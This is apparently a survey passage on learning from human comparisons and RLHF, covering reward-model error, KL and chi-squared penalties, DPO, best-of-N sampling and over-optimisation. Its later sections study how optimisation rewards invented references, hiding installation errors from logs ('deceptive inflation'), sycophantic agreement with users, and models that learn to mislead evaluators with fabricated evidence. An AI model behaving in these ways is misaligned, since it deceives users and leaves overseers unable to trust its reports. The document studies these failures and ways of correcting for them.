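Comparisons can be more consistent than scores, as well as easier to give. Two raters may agree that one explanation is better but disagree about whether it deserves a 6 or an 8. The statistical reason, from the analysis of offsets, is that taking differences removes any strictness or leniency that applies equally to all the answers to a prompt.

Truth labels are also coarse. If one biography has one false claim out of ten and another has ten out of ten, a rater who labels whole answers has to mark both "false", while a rater who compares them would favour the first. Similarly, "Kalai was born in autumn" and a full correct date are both true, but raters who compare them can reward the date for being more informative.

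Comparisons of false answers can even locate the true one if some are closer to it than others. Suppose a rater knows Kalai's birthday and always prefers the date closer to it within the calendar year. Each choice between two wrong dates shows on which side of their midpoint the birthday lies, so about nine well-chosen comparisons can find it among 365 dates. Eliminating dates one at a time would take 183 guesses on average. But the learner has to know that the rater judges by closeness, because a rater who prefers summer dates would also choose consistently.

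## From an accurate reward model to a reliable model

The bounds on learning a reward from comparisons limit the reward model's error on answers like those the raters compared. Training against the reward model changes which answers the policy gives, so a reward model that does well on held-out comparisons can still lead the policy to give false answers.

Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly half the time. A reward model scores true answers 1 and false answers 0, except that it scores false answers 2 when they cite a convincing invented reference. These exceptions make up one in 1,000 of the model's answers. If we pair random true answers with random false ones, the reward model still scores the true answer higher in 99.8% of pairs.

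### The KL-regularised objective and DPO

For a given prompt, let π_ref(a) be the probability that the starting model gives answer a. RLHF usually looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero if the policy is identical to the starting model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The developer chooses the weight β.

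To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π_r). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

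DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, uses the same equation in reverse. Every policy π that gives each possible answer some probability is the best policy for the reward β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons by maximising

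$$\sum \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_-)}\right),$$

where a₊ is the preferred answer, a₋ the rejected one and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Direct preference optimisation saves the developer from training a separate reward model, but it doesn't remove the errors such a model would make. The policy contains an implicit reward, which can be wrong about answers the comparisons rarely include. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how optimising too hard would affect it.

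### How reward error carries over to a new policy

Let Δ(a) be the absolute error in the estimated reward of answer a, and suppose the raters' data come from the starting model. Let C_max be the largest value of π(a)/π_ref(a), the factor by which training has raised an answer's probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\,\Delta(a)\right]\le C_{\max}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta].$$

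The average error under the new policy is thus at most C_max times the average error on the data. This bound depends on the single answer whose probability rose most. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use an average instead, the *coverage coefficient*

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

If ε is the root-mean-square reward error on the data, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

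$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]\le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

A low coefficient means good coverage. (When comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant per prompt, a similar inequality holds for the gaps between rewards.)

In the example, the reward model is wrong by two points on 0.1% of answers, so its average error is 0.002 and ε is about 0.063. The coverage coefficient is 2 for a policy that gives only true answers, in their original proportions, and 1,000 for a policy that always gives the answer with the invented reference. For the second policy, both inequalities allow an average error of two points, which is the error that occurs.

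### Choosing the best of N answers

A policy's output can shift towards reward errors without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing the invented reference, the probability that at least one of 1,000 answers contains it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The system selects such an answer whenever there is one.

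| Answers in the pool | False answers returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

A pool of ten answers nearly always includes a true one. Enlarging the pool further mainly raises the chance that it includes a false answer the reward model mistakenly rates highly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this pattern is general. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and N is large enough to find answers as good as those of a comparison policy π*, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

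$$\frac{R\,C(\pi^*)\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. With the best N, the bound on the loss shrinks like ε^(2/3), more slowly than ε itself. They also construct cases in which the loss grows like ε√N, up to logarithmic factors. For coverage coefficients C of at least 16, they prove that every method's worst-case loss is at least ¼ε√C.

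Best-of-N comes close to that limit when answers are either right or wrong and N is well chosen. A policy that keeps only the right answers raises all their probabilities by the same factor, so C and C_max are equal. But the best N depends on how often the reward model makes a bad mistake on the given prompt, which a developer usually doesn't know.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by how often the chosen answer beats one from the starting model. By this measure, a well-chosen N is optimal for graded rewards too, although a very large N still does harm. Win rates suit essays or conversation better than facts, since one false answer can beat another.

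### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

A KL penalty charges for the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability. Raising the invented reference from 0.1% to certainty costs only log 1,000, or about 6.9, times β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the change itself. In its pure form it replaces the KL term with (β/2)C(π), so the same move costs 500β. The best policy is then

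$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

The table gives the share of true answers in the example after perfect optimisation. The starting share is 50%.

| Penalty weight β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
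|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.3 | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 89.8% |

With a KL penalty, no choice of the weight β raises the share of true answers above about 92%. A large β leaves too many ordinary false answers, while a β below about 0.16 makes the invented reference more common than the true answers. If the invented reference were a thousand times rarer, at one answer in a million, that threshold would only fall to about 0.08. So even an extremely low average error in the reward model does not protect against strong optimisation.

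The chi-squared penalty works because it uses the same coefficient that limits the reward error. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the estimated reward minus (β/2)C(π). The reward model may overestimate π̂ by up to ε√C(π̂), but π̂ has also paid a penalty of (β/2)C(π̂). The difference between these two amounts is at most ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. Comparing π̂ with any other policy π* then gives

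$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\pi^*)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Here the loss is how far π̂'s true reward falls below that of π*. With β = ε/√C(π*), the right side equals 2ε√C(π*). In the example, this guarantees at most 18% false answers, while the actual rate is 2.4%. The bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂, so the policy can't do badly merely because it moved to answers that the data cover poorly. This is a form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues proposed, but it is easier to apply to a neural network.

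Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the idea with a one-line change to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log w in the DPO formula with w + log w, where w is the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a), and it also limits extreme values. They prove that χPO needs at most on the order of C(π*)/e² comparisons to come within e of a policy π*, ignoring other factors. One of those factors grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as in the reward estimation bound. They assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy under the new penalty, and that the implicit rewards are bounded.

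They also construct a case in which DPO fails. The starting model gives a safe answer half the time and two risky answers very rarely. One risky answer is better than the safe one and the other is worse, but the comparison data may well include neither. If the fitted reward favours the worse one, DPO with a small β moves much of its probability to that answer, and every answer in the data becomes less likely, an instance of likelihood displacement. In a more elaborate construction, DPO fails for every choice of β, and adding ordinary imitation to DPO doesn't prevent the failure. χPO still performs comparably to the safe answer, because the starting model gives that answer often.

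In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods did about equally well in the standard setting (first row). χPO did better when the penalty was weak or training ran longer, but even χPO got worse with more passes at β = 0.05.

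Huang, Block and colleagues apply the same penalty to sampling, by accepting or rejecting each answer with a probability that depends on its score. They sampled 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small model, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the penalised method's change of +0.9% was within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the penalised method by 12.4%. The penalty is thus most useful when the reward model is poor.

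Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) partly defend the KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They show that if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high estimated reward with no real improvement. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. But the light-tailed result applies to utility with no upper limit, and a scale that measures only truth has one, because an answer can't be better than true. In the example above, a weak KL penalty ruins the model even though no error exceeds two points.

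### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold reward is

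$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty weight. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

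In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most recent measurements of how much further a policy can safely be optimized when its reward model is trained on more comparisons. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then applied best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. With M comparisons, this peak closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are constants. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

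Growth on that curve is very slow. Repeating the improvement obtained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fits almost as well and gives a figure of 150 million.

Their theory explains the square root by giving every answer an independent, normally distributed reward, so comparisons provide information only about the answers they include. The best of m such answers lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A KL budget of K limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The two match when K is about log m, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Independent rewards resemble facts that follow no pattern, but truth has a maximum and normally distributed rewards do not. The experiments also measured agreement with a gold model's preferences, not truth.

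### Rare false claims

A test set drawn from typical answers is a poor way to find the error in the example. Of 10,000 random pairs, about 20 include the invented reference, so the mistake lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. That is less than the standard error of the measurement, which is about 0.3 points for a reward model with 88% accuracy.

This problem is probably worse for factual accuracy. Comparison data include few examples of any particular false claim, so the reward model must rely on general signs of accuracy, such as precise wording or a citation. These signs help it distinguish true claims from obvious errors, but not from errors that are hard to spot. The reward model's average accuracy is therefore least informative about the errors that are most likely to score well, and optimisation makes those errors more common.

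Studies of reward-model benchmarks partly support this concern. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy. The training reward rose in both runs, but performance on separate tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better policy, and that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by lengthening answers. By contrast, *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its accuracy scores strongly predict results in best-of-N sampling, though RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. Ordinary accuracy matters a great deal under light optimisation, as the pool of ten answers shows, and rare errors matter more as optimisation gets stronger.

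Developers can look for these errors by choosing carefully which answers to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that overrates a rare group of bad answers, in a setting where each expert label corrects the judge's score for that answer only. Suppose there are 1,000 such answers, and the starting model produces each with a probability of one in a million. If experts label random answers from that model, about 165 of the 1,000 remain uncorrected after 1.8 million labels, and strong optimisation can still find them.

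Their alternative, *envelope sampling*, has experts label answers from the policy that results from training against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on that policy's rarer answers. The labels therefore cover answers that exploit the judge. If optimisation is strong enough to expose all 1,000 answers, their theorem shows that about 20,000 labels correct them all with 95% probability. The method assumes that the judge is never too far from the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede a developer usually can't verify. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, labels chosen this way reduced exploitation of the judge, while labels on the starting model's answers did not.

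### What good coverage can guarantee

With a chi-squared penalty, the trained policy provably competes with every policy that the data cover well, and these may include one that abstains when it should. Suppose the starting model answers correctly half the time on questions it has some knowledge of, and says "I don't know" a tenth of the time on the rest. If the two groups are equally common, a policy that is always right on the first group and always abstains on the second has a coverage coefficient of (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The starting model already gives each of this policy's responses some of the time, so training only has to make them more likely.

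However, the bound 2ε√6 guarantees a small loss only if the reward model is very accurate. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, ε must be about 0.01 or less. If all of the reward model's mistakes are two points in size, it can make them on at most one answer in 38,000. This accuracy is sufficient, but a real model may need much less.

Coverage doesn't help with facts the model has never seen. If the starting model guesses birthdays at random, a policy that always gives the right date has a coverage coefficient of 365, which is large but finite. The greater difficulty is the reward model, which would have to recognise each correct date and can't learn to do so from comparisons about other people.

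The guarantee also requires a single reward behind the raters' choices. If their preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a learner can still look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of that policy alone is not enough to find it, however many comparisons the learner has, even when only two patterns of preference are possible.

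## Raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones

Even raters who value truth may prefer false answers if they can't tell which answers are true. The harm depends largely on how often they check the answers.

### A rater who sometimes checks

Suppose a rater compares a confident guess with "I don't know". With probability c, the rater looks up the fact and prefers the guess only if it is true. Otherwise the rater goes by impression and prefers the guess with probability u. If a fraction p of such guesses are true, the guess wins with probability

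$$c\,p+(1-c)\,u.$$

With c = 0.3, u = 0.8 and p = 0, this is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The guesses are never right, but they beat "I don't know" in 56% of comparisons. After 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that the guesses have not won a majority. After 1,000, the chance is below 0.01%.

For guesses that are never right, the result reverses when (1 − c)u drops below one half. At u = 0.8, this happens when raters check more than 37.5% of the time. The last column of the table covers guesses that are sometimes right, assuming the reward model can't distinguish true ones from false ones, as with birthdays absent from its training data.

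| Share of comparisons checked | Win rate of a guess that is never right | Accuracy above which guesses win a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | They always do |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 16% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

Training can turn raters' slight preference for guessing into a strong tendency to guess. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 56% win rate for guessing corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of guessing by (0.56/0.44)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a model that initially guesses half the time ends up guessing 92% of the time. If raters checked 45% of comparisons instead of 30%, the same model would end up guessing 8% of the time.

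### Random errors and shared errors

Random errors do much less harm. If a rater knows the truth but presses the wrong button with probability ε, the better answer still wins most comparisons as long as ε is below one half. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove that a modified version of DPO comes within the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

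of the best policy, where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of comparisons. Matching the error-free bound therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is about 6 times as many at ε = 30% and 100 times as many at 45%. The theorem assumes a simple (log-linear) form of policy and a starting model with good coverage.

Experiments also show that reward models can work well when many of their training labels are randomly wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 80.4%. Aouad and colleagues, who still found their growth curve with noisy labels, suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

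The rater in the checking model has about the same overall error rate. If half the guesses are true, the rater chooses wrongly 56% of the time when the guess is false and 14% of the time when it is true, for an average of 35%. But more data can't average out the errors on false guesses, because the rater is wrong about those more often than not. Adding raters doesn't help either. If five such raters vote independently, a false guess wins the majority 61% of the time, and with 101 raters it wins about 89% of the time. Voting improves the outcome only if each rater checks more than 37.5% of the time.

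*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction and argues that a reward model is likely to learn a bias that raters share. Its example is a shift in the raters' preference from 50% to 53%. By the calculation above, even that shift would raise the share of answers with the favoured behaviour from 50% to 77% at β = 0.1.

Raters can agree and still be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) had two raters label replies as correct, incorrect or abstained. Among the replies they both labelled, 19 only asked for missing information. Both raters marked all 19 as incorrect, although the rubric counted them as abstentions. After reviewing 468 replies with clarifying or refusing language, the researchers changed 247 labels to "abstained". Training on the original labels would have penalised a model for asking what the user meant.

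Raters may not notice errors in their own recorded choices. In an experiment from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants failed to detect 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their preference. When Wu corrupted half of a reward model's training labels, best-of-N selection did no better than random choice, but the reward model's scores kept rising with N, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen improvement.

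### When part of the truth is hidden

Sometimes a rater can't check because the relevant events are out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case. A model's actions lead to a sequence of events s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), forms a belief B about what happened, and judges by the value expected under that belief:

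$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\,|\,O(s))}\,[G(s')].$$

The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with G_obs in place of G. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore learns G_obs up to a constant. It then searches for the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of the highest J, the average of G. The same holds for DPO.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. A rater who is not suspicious enough will prefer the clean log to one that shows an error, so RLHF will teach the assistant to hide errors. The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy makes the rater overestimate its results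 more than the truly best policy does, and it has a higher J_obs.

*Overjustification* is the opposite failure. A successful installation may leave no trace in the log, so a sceptical rater underestimates it. The assistant then learns to print long progress reports that the rater would rather not read. These reports reduce the rater's underestimation but also lower the true value of the work. In factual answers, an invented reference could produce the first failure, and a true answer padded with unwanted citations could be an example of the second. Neither definition requires intent from the model.

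Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Suppose the policy that RLHF favours is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy is not optimal under J_obs. Then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. If E⁺ and E⁻ are a policy's average over- and underestimation, then

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}-J=E^{+}-E^{-}.$$

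The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how common they are. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears for a perfectly rational rater who knows the policy exactly. In the checking model, such a rater would know that the guesses are never right, so u would be zero. Actual raters don't know how accurate the model they are judging is.

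### Correcting for what the rater missed

A developer who knows what raters see and believe can recover some of the lost information. Lang and colleagues prove that, given this knowledge, unlimited comparisons determine the true values up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, the set of all changes to the values that leave the raters' expectations the same.

Suppose a rater can never check dates and believes that any stated date has a 60% chance of being true. The rater's comparisons can reveal only the weighted average 0.6 × (value of a true date) + 0.4 × (value of a false date). This average is 0.2 if the rater values true dates at 1 and false dates at −1, but also if the rater values true dates at −1 and false dates at 2. The rater would make the same choices in both cases, even though in the second the rater values false dates more than true ones.

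The ambiguity disappears if raters sometimes check the answers and record when they did. In the original example, raters check about 3,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and all of those favour "I don't know" over a false guess. Discarding the unchecked comparisons removes the bias but leaves only 30% of the data. This works only if raters report their checks honestly and check obscure facts too. If they check only what is easy to look up, the remaining comparisons provide no direct evidence about facts that are harder to check.

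If the developer knows only the rates c and u, the accuracy of the guesses follows from their win rate:

$$p=\frac{\text{win rate}-(1-c)\,u}{c}.$$

A win rate of 0.56 correctly gives p = 0. But if the developer assumes u is 0.7 when it is actually 0.8, the estimate of p is 23%. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionally small errors in the inferred values, but the multiplier can be large. Here it is (1 − c)/c, or about 2.3, and it rises to 19 if raters check only 5% of comparisons.

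Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases of software installation, all of which ordinary RLHF failed in. Accounting for the rater's view produced the best policy in three cases, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. The rater was artificial, and the researchers knew its beliefs exactly.

A simpler precaution is to show the reward model only what the rater saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes this for cases where the model understands those observations no better than the rater does. A reward model that also sees errors hidden from the rater might learn from the rater's choices to reward them.

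### Do raters prefer agreement to truth?

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also increased that chance.

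A second experiment used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It scored the persuasive reply above a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

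But users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't always a preference for falsehood. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade both the user's claim and the replies in three datasets. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

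| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Raters preferred agreement with factual claims more strongly when the claims were valid, which counts against the idea that they reward flattery in general. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model may still learn to favor agreement from the many valid claims, and then favor it for false ones too. The datasets also differ a lot. Chatbot Arena collects users' votes on replies to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

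Deployed models can be much more sycophantic than these gaps might suggest. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average when a user simply stated a wrong belief. This figure doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from raters. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

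### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let q be the starting model's probability of agreeing. In the notation used earlier for the KL penalty, let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ the average over its correcting replies. Under the best policy, the probability of agreeing changes by

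$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1-m_0)}{q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Because of the factor q(1 − q), a model nearly certain to correct the user changes less. The same formula applies to guessing and abstaining in the checking model. At β = 0.1, a model that initially guesses 50% of the time ends up guessing 92% of the time, while one that starts at 1% reaches about 10%.

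When optimisation is weak, whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends only on the average rewards of agreeing and correcting replies. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of agreement beating correction are positive on average. Replies that win more often can still have the lower average reward. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply 60% of the time against nine of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so training reduces sycophancy even though agreement wins most comparisons. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring replies of each kind matter most, and the effect can reverse.

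Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

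Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. Their theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and they did not test the penalty. They recognise that a program may not detect agreement reliably. An equally serious difficulty is that the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so if the raters don't know whether it is, that information has to come from somewhere else.

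### Training that makes errors harder to see

The checking model treats c and u as fixed, but training can make false answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with human evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could read the passage. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

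The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements on this task and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the table, "wrong answers approved" covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluator errors: before | After | Wrong answers approved: before | After |
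|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the evaluators' own tests.

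When Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the numbers may not apply to newer models or more careful raters. But the experiment shows that a checking rate that was high enough before training may be too low afterwards. If training raises u from 0.8 to 0.9, the required rate rises from 37.5% to 44%.

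*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more frequent in a test that used a marketplace scenario. These included unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements.

### Does human feedback set a permanent limit?

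The main theorem of *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) states that a learner that depends on human feedback keeps an error above some positive floor, however much data it has. But the theorem assumes that every solution that looks best under human feedback is worse than the truly best solution by at least a fixed positive amount, and that amount is the floor in the conclusion. The proof adds only that a learner with enough data approaches the solutions that human feedback favours. So the theorem assumes that human feedback favours the wrong solution, which is the question at issue. In the checking model, the answer depends on whether c is above or below 37.5%.

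The paper also claims that the floor follows whenever feedback loses information about the truth, and it counts random annotation noise as part of that loss. This claim is too strong. If raters reverse 30% of true/false labels at random, each label loses information, but the majority of many labels on the same statement is still right. In another theorem, the paper infers a loss from any bias that differs between policies. Suppose a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, and raters add half a point to the false one because it sounds confident. The bias is uneven, but the true answer still scores higher, at 1 to 0.5.

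A narrower result in the paper is sound. If two possible truths produce identical feedback, no learner can tell them apart from that feedback alone. Lang and colleagues describe the same kind of ambiguity. It disappears if another source, such as a document or a program's output, distinguishes the two.

The experiments provide little support for a floor. On real preference data, the reward models trained only on human choices did worse than chance, picking the preferred reply less than half the time, which suggests a problem with the set-up. Their accuracy was also mostly still rising with more data. On mathematics problems, accuracy reached 100% when the researcher replaced the human signal with a label for whether each answer was correct, but that label was also the measure of success.

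### Helping raters check

Expert raters and better tools can both raise c. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a task in which raters judge individual sentences using online research, an AI fact-checking assistant or both. They can mark a sentence as inaccurate or unsupported. The "unsupported" label matters for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because there may be no published evidence against an invented one. Experts help only if they know the fact or can find it, and an assistant helps only if its errors differ from the rater's.

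Expert time is limited, so developers need to know where to use it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how individual comparisons affect a reward model, and uses the estimates to detect biased labels and guide non-experts towards expert judgement. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers an oracle that flags prompts with biased feedback so that a learner can concentrate its questions there. In the checking model, asking the same raters more questions about flagged prompts would only repeat their error. Developers could instead use the flags to send those prompts to raters who check.

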